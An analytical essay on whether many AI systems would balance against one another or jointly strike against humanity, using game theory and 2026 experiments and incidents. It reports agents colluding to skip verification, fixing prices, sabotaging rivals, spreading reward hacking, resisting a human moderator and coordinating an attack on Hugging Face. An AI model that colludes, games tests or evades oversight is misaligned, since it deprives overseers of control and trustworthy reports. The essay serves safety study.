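Some states bandwagon, meaning they join the strongest party. Weak states may do so because resistance looks hopeless, but *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) drew attention to states that join a rising power for a share of the gains. A rising power can encourage this by buying off its opponents one at a time. The opponents may also disagree about which state is the real danger, and weakening one state that could dominate may make it easier for another to do so.

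Most of the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked beyond it in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, and the book by Kaufman and colleagues presents eight case studies from the same project, including the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China's Warring States. Usually, one state came to dominate. In China, for example, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE. Kaufman and colleagues allow that states in these cases may have tried to balance and failed. Waltz would then be right about how states behave but wrong about the usual outcome.

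Balance-of-power theory may not apply to every kind of power. According to *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, it fits the European continent but not the global maritime system, because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory. That would explain why no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. An AI system that became powerful by selling useful services might likewise meet little resistance until its rivals' owners depended on it.

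One factor that Kaufman and colleagues discuss suggests that AI systems would be worse than states at balancing. A single state dominates more easily when it can turn what it conquers into further strength. Ancient empires had to garrison and administer a new province before they got much out of it. An AI system that captured a working data centre could start running copies of itself there almost at once.

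### Would AI systems have the means and the motive to balance?

Other AI systems could balance against a rising one only if they noticed the threat in time to respond, some of them survived the opening attack, and they had something worth defending.

An army gathering on a border is hard to hide. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily see what the systems inside them are doing. An AI system could break into its rivals' networks and wait there without moving anything they would notice. AI systems could help detect this by watching one another continuously, and people already use some of them as monitors. But a monitor that detects a break-in still has to work out who is responsible.

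A state that loses its first battles can retreat and rebuild, as the Soviet Union did after 1941. AI systems have an advantage here because copies of a model's weights can exist in many places, and an attacker may not find them all. However, a copy can't do anything until somebody loads it onto working, powered chips, so backups don't provide a second-strike capability if the attacker controls the chips.

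The most doubtful part of comparing AI systems to states is the motive for balancing against a stronger power. States do this to protect their independence, but AI systems currently have none, since their developers can retrain or delete them at any time. A system that expects its developer to replace it next year loses little if another AI takes over first. It would defend the existing order only if it expected to do worse under the AI that took over.

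AI systems might see humanity as the dominant power, since people own the hardware and can switch it off. By Waltz's reasoning, they would then balance against people before they worried about one another. Until some AI becomes more threatening to the others than people are, his reasoning doesn't support the hope that AI systems would protect people.

Companies and governments have a stake in the status quo, which gives them a reason to order their AI systems to resist a rival's takeover, even if the systems have no motive of their own to resist. This check works for as long as the systems follow orders.

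### A race between attack and defence

How much time the threatened systems would have is the subject of *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They consider AI systems that seek power and can improve themselves, and ask whether one or several will survive. The first system to become capable enough has a reason to disable the others before they can interfere with its plans. The others can foresee this and will try to build defences. In the simplest version of the model, the outcome depends on three lengths of time:

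- **Attack time** is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long the follower needs to put a defence in place.
- **Lag** is how far the follower's development is behind the leader's.

An attack permanently disables any system that has no defence yet, and a finished defence always holds. The leader is therefore the only survivor if

attack time < lag + defence time.

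Suppose an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes six. A follower that is three days behind will finish its defence on day nine and survive, but one that is five days behind will finish on day eleven, too late. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag is fatal, so defence has to be quicker than attack to make up for the late start.

When the three times are uncertain, the model gives the probability of a single survivor. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, and modest uncertainty about each, a single survivor is almost certain. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, the probability is about 0.3%. Nobody knows the real values, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that attacks will be quicker than defences and that the lag may be longer than the attack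 time. Either condition would be enough to leave one survivor.

Their case that attacks will be quicker comes from cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. They also cite Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who argue that the advantage can pass to the defender as both sides invest more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender have the same chance of finding any given one. If that chance is 1%, the attacker will know of about one flaw that the defender has missed. If it is 50%, the attacker will know of 25 such flaws. Above 50% the number falls again, to about one at 99% and 0.1 at 99.9%. On these assumptions, better AI tools for finding flaws would favour attackers at first, and defenders only once the tools could find nearly every flaw.

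The lag between developers will tend to be small if many of them are working on advanced systems. But if progress comes in unpredictable jumps, whoever makes the first one may be far ahead for a while.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the systems choose whether to attack. A leader might hold back if it doubted that it would win, or if failure would bring retaliation or deprive it of valuable trade. If failure had no penalty, the leader would attack if it had any chance of success. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

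More rivals make a complete victory harder, because the leader has to divide its resources and win a separate contest against each one. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each rival, and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all of nine rivals is 39%. But if all nine run the same vulnerable software, one attack may work on every system or on none, in which case the chance stays at 90%.

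### When AI systems fear one another

A leading AI system also has a motive for preventive attack, because a rival it leaves alone may overtake it and attack later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the usual commitment problem to prevent a deal, although they acknowledge that the leader might keep an agreement if it gained enough from trade.

In the model, a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack. It is less confident that its attack would succeed, and it has more reason to expect that someone else's attack is already on the way, which makes defence more valuable. Adding more systems strengthens both effects.

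This seems to contradict Schelling, who saw the suspicion of an attack as a reason to shoot first. But Schelling's burglar and householder could only shoot or hold back, whereas these systems can also build a defence. Uncertainty can then make an attack more or less likely, depending on how well the defence works.

Suppose being the sole survivor is worth 100 to a system, coexisting with its one rival is worth 60, and being destroyed is worth 0. The system expects its rival to attack if the rival is ahead and to defend if the rival is behind. A system that is behind and defends has a probability *d* of finishing its defence in time. A system that knows it is ahead should attack, because even a failed attack leaves it with 60. If it thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, attacking is worth 50 − 20*d*, since a rival that is ahead will strike first and destroy it. Defending is worth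 30 + 30*d*. Defending is therefore better if *d* is above 0.4, in which case uncertainty about which system is ahead prevents an attack. If *d* is below 0.4, each system should attack in the hope that it is ahead.

### A duel with three shooters

A three-way duel, which game theorists call a truel, shows how rivalry between the strong can protect the weak. As an illustration, suppose three shooters fire at the same moment, round after round, until at most one is left. Ann hits her target every time, Bob 80% of the time and Cal 50% of the time. Each aims at the strongest rival, so Ann fires at Bob while Bob and Cal fire at Ann.

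Bob dies in the first round because Ann never misses. Ann survives that round only if Bob and Cal both miss, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Nobody fires at Cal in that round, so he has a 90% chance of being the sole survivor after it. Otherwise he faces Ann alone and dies in the next round, with a 50% chance of killing her too. Cal is therefore the most likely to survive despite being the worst shot, while Ann, the best shot, survives 5% of the time.

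Now suppose Ann and Bob agree to kill Cal first and then fight each other. Cal is certain to die, and both of them gain from the agreement. But each would gain even more by breaking it:

| | Ann survives | Bob survives | Cal survives | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each aims at the strongest rival** | 5% | 0% | 90% | 5% |
| **Ann and Bob both fire at Cal first** | 10% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
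| **Ann breaks the agreement and fires at Bob** | 45% | 0% | 10% | 45% |
| **Bob breaks the agreement and fires at Ann** | 2% | 90% | 0% | 8% |

If both break the promise, the outcome is the same as in the first row. Cal's life depends on whether two people who mean to kill each other can keep a promise for one round. AI systems planning a joint strike would face the same commitment problem.

Both patterns recur in the literature on truels. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises a 1997 survey by Kilgour and Brams, who concluded that the best shot is in a weak position and pacts are fragile under many sets of rules. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes a version with turns, in which the two stronger players do best to target each other and the weakest can wait. Amengual and Toral (2006) review similar results in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*. Other findings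 depend heavily on details such as the order of firing and the number of rounds, so a truel cannot predict how a real conflict among AI systems would go.

Peace among the shooters is also hard to sustain. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) analyses truels between perfect shots who want above all to survive and would also prefer their opponents dead. All three holding their fire is never an equilibrium, and if they fire simultaneously over several rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is that everybody dies. If they could make an enforceable agreement, all three might live. Even without enforcement they have some reason for restraint, because anyone who breaks the truce by killing one opponent then has to fight the other. Kilgour and Brams found that a truel with no fixed end can also discourage shooting, since nobody can plan on having the last shot.

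People control the hardware at present, so their position may be closer to Ann's, whom both of the others fire at, than to that of Cal, the weakest party, whom the stronger two ignore while they fight each other. People would get Cal's protection only after losing most of their power.

Even Cal is less safe than he looks, because the duel as described leaves out stray bullets. Suppose each shot that Ann and Bob fire at each other also has a 30% chance of killing him. His chance of surviving the first round's stray bullets is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and his overall chance of survival falls from 90% to 44%.

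### One attacker among friendly systems

People might be in danger even if most AI systems were on their side. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that friendly superintelligent systems would not guarantee protection against a hostile one, because some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. In the paper's example, an AI secretly prepares a contagious, lethal virus and then releases it. Friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would take months or years, during which many people could die and the attacker could release more viruses.

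This kind of offence-dominance differs from the one in *The Polarity Problem*, where a quick attack lets one AI system eliminate the others. A virus would not directly harm the other systems, so it could kill a large part of humanity without changing the balance among AIs. Systems that cared only about their own position might see no reason to intervene, unless they still relied on people to run power stations and make chips.

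Defenders can prepare before an attack, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment and maintaining factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Such preparation would weaken the argument, because the delay that Bengio and colleagues describe comes mostly from work that has not started when the virus appears. But defenders have to prepare for each of the many weapons an attacker could choose.

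The threat of punishment could deter an AI that valued its own survival, if the other AIs could identify it as the attacker. If they could not, an attack might also turn them against one another, as Burns feared an untraceable act of mischief could do to nuclear powers.

### What people would get from a balance

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer with several surviving AI systems than with one. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A sole survivor would then have a 10% chance of sharing them, but if many systems survived, about a tenth would do so and could argue or fight for people. Even if few systems share human values, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states often do.

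As with Drexler's critics, the benefit of having many systems depends on how independent they are. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one of 20 independent systems does is 88%. If all 20 share the flaws of similar training, that chance may be little better than 10%. And one friendly system out of 20 might not be able to protect anyone.

They also acknowledge that people could be civilian casualties of a conflict among AIs, and that if such conflict persisted long enough, gambling once on a single system might be safer. For example, if each decade has a 20% chance of a war that would wipe out humanity, the chance that humanity survives a century is about 11%, hardly better than the original gamble.

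AI systems at war would have good reason to attack things that people need. A rival's data centres depend on power stations, cables and cooling water that also serve homes and hospitals. If the rival had spread copies of itself across the internet, the surest way to remove it might be to shut down large parts of the network. An attacker might also target the technicians who kept the rival's hardware running, because they would be as useful to it as soldiers. A fight that stayed within software could do much less damage, but balance-of-power theory gives no reason to expect that it would stay there.

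People who relied on AI systems to defend them might not understand the conflict well enough to tell whether those systems were protecting them or exaggerating the danger. The defenders would also need access to weapons and critical networks, which would make it easier for them to take over. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. By that definition, people could keep their elections and courts but still live under their defenders' hegemony, with no say in when they went to war.

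A stable balance of power can also fail to protect the weak. Great powers have often preserved a balance by ensuring that when one gained territory, the others gained some too. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the whole of Poland, partly to stop any one of them from gaining too much on the others. AI systems with no hostility towards people could settle their disputes over land, energy and computing power in the same way, by taking these resources from people.

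Bengio and colleagues argue that deals between people and AI systems would last only while neither side could be sure of winning a conflict. They compare this with a predator that would harm itself by wiping out its prey. By the same logic, people would be more likely to have a place in the balance of power if they controlled something the AI systems needed. If two rival groups of AI systems each held 45% of the world's computing power and people held the other 10%, both groups would have reason to seek people's support. A group that grew to 55% could manage without it.

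## What have experiments and incidents shown about groups of AI agents?

Because nobody can safely test whether AI systems would join an attack on humanity, researchers study how groups of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) treat one another in games and shared workplaces. In these settings, agents have colluded, copied one another's cheating, sabotaged rivals and negotiated truces. In 2026, agents at OpenAI also began coordinating without permission during training and testing, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on another company's servers.

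The relevance of these experiments and incidents to a joint strike depends on what the agents wanted. Copies with the same goal don't need the kind of deal that rivals would. Agents that share a reward don't have to trust one another to divide it. And agents that cheat to pass a test may not want to escape human control.

### Collusion without a plan

Many safety schemes have one AI agent check another's work. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) used a game to test what happens when two agents check each other for a long time. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reused the game and describes its rules. In each of ten rounds, both agents do a task of their own, such as analysing code or extracting records, then exchange messages and vote to accept or reject the other's work. The instructions allow an agent to accept only after it has read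 the other's complete work log. But the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters per round, and a log usually has at least 3,000, so the only vote that follows the rule is to reject.

Each agent earns 10 points when it votes correctly on whether the work was right. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, the work was right about 87% of the time, so an agent that accepts without checking can expect 8.7 points per vote, while one that follows the rule can expect 1.3. The agent that follows the rule is repeatedly told that its vote was wrong. The agents write private notes between rounds, in which they gradually persuade themselves to relax the rule.

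Shi and colleagues found that, across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of the sequences, but never in the first round. On ten of the task sequences, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded in 85% of rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 in 82%, compared with 14% for Google's small open model Gemma 4.

The models also came to break the rule in different ways, according to *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated openly and agreed to approve each other's work because the log would not fit. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically broke the rule first and the other followed once it saw the reward. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly came to ignore the rule separately, without discussing it.

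Much of this is closer to correlated failure than conspiracy. An agent's own vote is worth 8.7 points if it accepts and 1.3 if it rejects, whatever its partner does, so each agent has a reason to break the rule alone. Luo and colleagues showed this by pairing an ordinary agent with one they had trained to follow the rule. The trained agent mostly followed it, but the ordinary one still accepted unverified work 69% of the time, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also ordinary. But the shared reward also gives each agent a motive to recruit its partner, since an agent gains another 10 points when its partner accepts its correct work.

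Reward alone does not explain the result. Rzeczpospolita reports that when the researchers simply rewarded agents for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. The models may have colluded only when they had a justification, such as that an accurate verdict mattered more than the paperwork. Wiping the agents' memory between rounds also eliminated the collusion, which supports Drexler's advice to use models that treat each problem separately. But collusion may persist once it has started. Luo and colleagues cite work by Cahyono in which colluding agents kept accepting unverified work after the incentive ended and they had a new partner.

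Training can remove most of the behaviour, at least in this game. Luo and colleagues rewarded a model for voting on the basis of evidence, and its collusion rate fell from 65% of rounds to 1%, with no detectable loss of skill at its own tasks. When the complete log arrived, the model still accepted the work 92% of the time, as often as before training, so it had not just learned to reject everything. However, they trained it on only one kind of rule and do not know how well the training would generalise to others.

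### Rivals with a common victim

Competing agents can still cooperate at somebody else's expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold the same product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Undercutting should drive prices down in such a market. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

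This resembles a deal among AI systems with different goals more closely than the peer-checking game does, since one seller's profit is of no use to another. But the sellers' deal was easy to keep because they could see cheating at once and respond by cutting their own prices in the next round. If a system broke its promise after a successful strike, the others might have no chance to punish it.

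*Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered competing agents secret tools for colluding in two games, one about deception and one about managing a shared resource. The agents were told that the tools were unfair and harmful to other players, but they used them whenever doing so gave a strategic advantage. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, six of seven leading models submitted code with a hidden flaw when given an incentive to do so, while OpenAI's GPT-5 largely refused.

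Researchers can also overcount collusion by relying on what agents write. *Colosseum* (2026), which presents a method for auditing groups of agents, stresses that agents may discuss a secret plan without acting on it. Its method therefore measures whether some agents pursued a hidden goal of their own and how much this harmed their assigned task. A written price agreement would be weak evidence of collusion if the sellers kept undercutting one another, but Anthropic's sellers did keep their prices in line.

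Similarity helps agents make the same choice without arranging it, as Parikh's word-naming experiment suggested. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same software project at the same time, 18 of them gave their first line of work the same name. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options and tended towards agreement, although nobody rewarded them for it. But agents that think alike can also converge on betrayal. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma at Anthropic, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which left them all worse off.

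### Three copies and one codebase

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three instances of the same Claude model incompatible goals. The instances had four hours to rewrite a piece of Python software, and the researchers told each one to use a different new language without mentioning the other instances. They ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents killed one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. This was a small-scale first strike, because the locked-out agents could no longer undo its work or retaliate. One instance of Claude Mythos Preview considered such a lockout and recognised that it would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but thought the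 alternative might be an endless fight that left the software unusable.

Other runs ended in a truce. The agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and often asked for a human to step in. This fits Fearon's view that parties who fight only because they misread each other should be able to settle by talking. It also shows that agents can do a lot of damage before they start talking.

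The models differed greatly in how their conflicts ended. The agents reached a truce in 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But Anthropic's researchers warn against concluding that greater ability brings peace. In some runs, Mythos agents locked the others out before negotiating, and a more capable agent can use force sooner.

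Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest to see which language performed best. The instance assigned to Rust looked for a test that would appear neutral but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the losing agents handed over the software. This was an impressive way to resolve the conflict, but the losers had abandoned their users' instructions under a deal that no user had approved. Users can find it hard to tell a truce between agents from collusion.

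Agents with different users also struggle when nobody wants conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) tested five leading models in 77 scenarios where several people had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Groups did worse when each person had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone. Without a way to communicate, the separate agents failed completely in two of the study's four settings. Communication narrowed the gap with the single agent but did not close it.

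Agents with a common goal may still fail to pool what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, and split the decisive ones among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, because their agents kept quiet about what only they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus. Systems planning a strike would face a similar problem if each knew something different about the defences.

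### How cheating spreads

Christiano's cascade can happen only if each defection makes the next more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured such an effect with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Vaid gave the agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid told them not to rig the tests, and to stop and report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated, or "reward hacked", if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

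Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. Vaid then gave agents a record of what teammates had submitted, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected by the automatic tests, and varied the number of accepted cheats in it. The share of agents that cheated rose steeply:

| Model | No cheats in view | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
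| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

About 44 in every 100 Luna agents were what Granovetter calls instigators, who act without seeing anyone else do so first, and another 52 needed to see only one other agent cheat. Luna's cheating rate with no cheats in view is much higher than 7% because agents in this experiment also read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate test, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had not read it and had an empty record.

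The agents had no shared plan and gained nothing from one another's cheating, because the system judged each submission by itself. They seem to have taken an accepted cheat partly as permission to cheat and partly as an example of how to do it. When an AI reviewer marked nearly every cheat as rejected, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh copy took over with only written notes.

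Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another. Small differences in the setting may therefore determine whether cheating spreads.

These were all small violations with an obvious local benefit, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An agent that copies a rigged answer might not copy an attack on people. But the results show that a developer cannot infer how copies of a model will behave in a group from how each behaves alone, even if they have the same weights and instructions.

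### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat, found traces of one another on an internal service, and turned it into a message board.

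*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, who work for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts and could redact non-public information.

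Most of these agents had different tasks, but they were all looking for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass a task that could not be solved. They sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The agents therefore cooperated across tasks and models, though all the models came from one developer.

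The agents divided up the work, traded help, and developed conventions for asking others to wait or stop. One long-running agent became a coordinator and, while active, issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little left to lose and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Wijk and colleagues found several cases of agents crashing or ending their own runs to get information for the others.

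The agents also interfered with one another's work. In a message published by OpenAI, one agent complained that others were blocking it and had ignored its requests to pause. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a peer told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, more than 90% soon took part. They often recognised that doing so was outside their task and wrong. One agent's reasoning, quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), ended, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles what Vaid saw in the laboratory. But the 90% figure does not describe AI agents in general, because agents mostly found the board by looking for a way to cheat, and tens of thousands of others never took part.

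The attack on Hugging Face ended without humans stopping it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the attack had produced little of use. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to stop the test runs. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, then quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs.

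The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Many had worked out the hidden strings days earlier, but a published description of the test had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they found the strings. OpenAI's version did not check this. A large group of capable agents had therefore acted for days on the same mistaken belief. Shared mistakes like this are one way that many systems could misjudge their chances of success together.

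OpenAI's account also suggests how hard it can be to keep such agents apart. Agents had used an earlier message board on the same service since May. An internal team noticed some of the activity late that month, but the managers who dealt with an outage in July did not know what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and agents rebuilt it almost as soon as testing resumed. OpenAI believes the behaviour came from training models to work in teams. It also found that unauthorised communication became more common as one training run went on.

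### The messages on a German wiki

Another group of agents had already been communicating on the public internet. In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report on about 18,000 posts by agents in a small German wiki for programmers. The agents, which called themselves OpenAI's, were working on tasks that required looking things up online. They shared answers and ways around the limits on what they could do. Von Arx and colleagues think this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

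Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI usano un sito per pianificare attacchi* reports about 3,700 identified agents. A volunteer moderator thought the posts were spam and deleted about 100 pages a day, while the agents wrote about 400 a day. Some agents noticed the deletions and made backup pages. The posts suddenly stopped on 22 June, most likely because OpenAI's staff had discovered them.

Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks without making it public, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents used the wiki to coordinate.

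The agents on the wiki had no reason to compete, because sharing an answer usually did them no harm and might get them one in return. They still resisted a human who was trying to stop them, in order to complete their tasks, although that human was a stranger cleaning up a website and had no authority over them.

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have caused trouble together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which they coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. It concludes that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and warns that misalignment that develops during a task could appear in many instances at once.

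### Who raises the alarm?

A plot is much riskier if any member might report it. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents sometimes greatly reduced cheating. When the team's record showed one cheat and no sign that the system had accepted it, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

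*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes agents that reported a cheat to the rest of their group without being prompted to. Vaid notes that these agents could not stop the cheat from spreading. This kind of opposition protects people only if the report reaches someone with the power to act.

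Some models report problems more readily than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's main test, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. This reliability may not extend to Anthropic's other models. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

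None of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board told OpenAI about it, and Axios reports that only a handful considered doing so. If each agent had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting, there would have been only about a 5% chance that none would report. The true chance was therefore probably very low, or the agents' choices were closely linked. Agents could stay silent without being loyal to the group. At least one concluded that what the others were doing was malicious and took no part. Vaid's instructions to agents included how to report a problem, but OpenAI's agents may have had no obvious way to raise an alarm.

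Agents may also stay silent because they assume the problem is somebody else's. Srinivasan and colleagues studied this in cooperative teams of safety-trained agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). On software and consulting tasks, agents in a team checked less than an agent working alone and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Asking the agents to criticise one another did not reliably help, but putting one of them in charge of safety did. A plotter could benefit from this passivity without recruiting anybody.

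Models also acted to protect other models in a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, covered in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). A model that disobeys orders to protect another is directly resisting human control, so this behavior matters more for a joint strike than cheating on a test does. Critics suggest that the models may only have imitated human loyalty from their training text, and Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks the safer conclusion is that they are "just doing weird things". Imitated loyalty could still obstruct a shutdown, but it may be less dependable than a shared goal if the model being protected is a rival.

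### Sharing a score and sharing a victory

The cases differ in what the agents wanted and in whether one could gain without costing another anything:

| Case | Different goals or copies? | Shared reward? | What they were after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer checking** | Copies with similar tasks | Yes | Points for accurate votes |
| **Price setting** | Each wanted its own profit | No, but high prices helped all of them | Buyers' money |
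| **Rewriting software** | Copies with incompatible instructions | No | Control of one codebase |
| **Faulty tests** | Copies with the same problem | No | A pass from an automatic test |
| **Hugging Face** | Several models with different tasks but a common obstacle | No, but one cheat could help all of them | A pass from an automatic scorer |
| **German wiki** | Agents with similar look-up tasks | None reported | Answers to their tasks |

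The OpenAI agents show that hundreds of AI systems can find one another, organise and attack a real target without human instructions. It was reasonable to doubt this before 2026. They also show that agents will sometimes take risks for the group, so free-riding seems less of an obstacle to a joint strike than it would be among purely selfish systems.

However, the agents had unusually little to lose. In the joining condition, an agent compares its payoff from a failed attack, *f*, with its payoff if nothing happens, *c*. An agent with an impossible task expected to fail the test whether it behaved or not, so in terms of its score both payoffs were about zero, and joining made sense if there was any chance of success. A system with a tolerable position under human control has more to lose, and in the earlier example with two equal systems it needed to be 60% confident in its partner.

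The agents also didn't have to trust one another to share the proceeds, because they could all use the same trick to fool a scorer, and one agent passing didn't stop another from passing. Computing power, energy and control over the future are different, because whatever one system takes is unavailable to the others. The commitment problem arises when systems have to divide things like these, and the attack on Hugging Face offers no evidence about whether AI systems could solve it.

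The closest test of that problem is Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, because only one language could win. The agents fought at first, and the outcome depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 agents nearly always made peace, but they were copies of one model, they could ask a human to settle the dispute, and the losers gave up only their choice of programming language.

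## How can people deter, bargain with or pre-empt many AI systems?

People can threaten to punish AI systems that attack, offer them something better than their share of the gains from a successful attack, or shut them down first. When there are many systems, whatever people do to one also changes what the others expect.

### Deterrence needs a culprit

A threat deters a system only if attacking would leave it worse off than holding back. Salib and Goldstein point out that legal penalties add no deterrence if misaligned systems already expect people to delete them. People therefore have to leave well-behaved systems something they would lose by attacking.

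They also have to punish the right system. In the earlier example with two equal systems, each had to be 60% confident that the other would join, because people would destroy a lone attacker and spare the bystander. If people respond differently, the required confidence changes:

| What people do after one system attacks alone | Confidence a system needs in its partner |
|---|---|
| **Destroy the attacker** | 60% |
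| **Destroy both systems** | 38% |
| **Destroy one of them, chosen by guesswork** | 30% |
| **Destroy neither** | Any chance is enough |

Guessing is worse than destroying both, because an attacker may escape while a bystander dies for what it did.

People would often find it difficult to identify which AI system had attacked. A system could work through stolen accounts or imitate another model's code, as Anthropic's agents did when they fought over a piece of software. Even when people know which instance attacked, they have to decide how much to delete. Deleting one instance hardly matters if thousands of copies have the same goal. Deleting the model's weights would remove copies that had done nothing, although they probably share the goal that led the one to attack.

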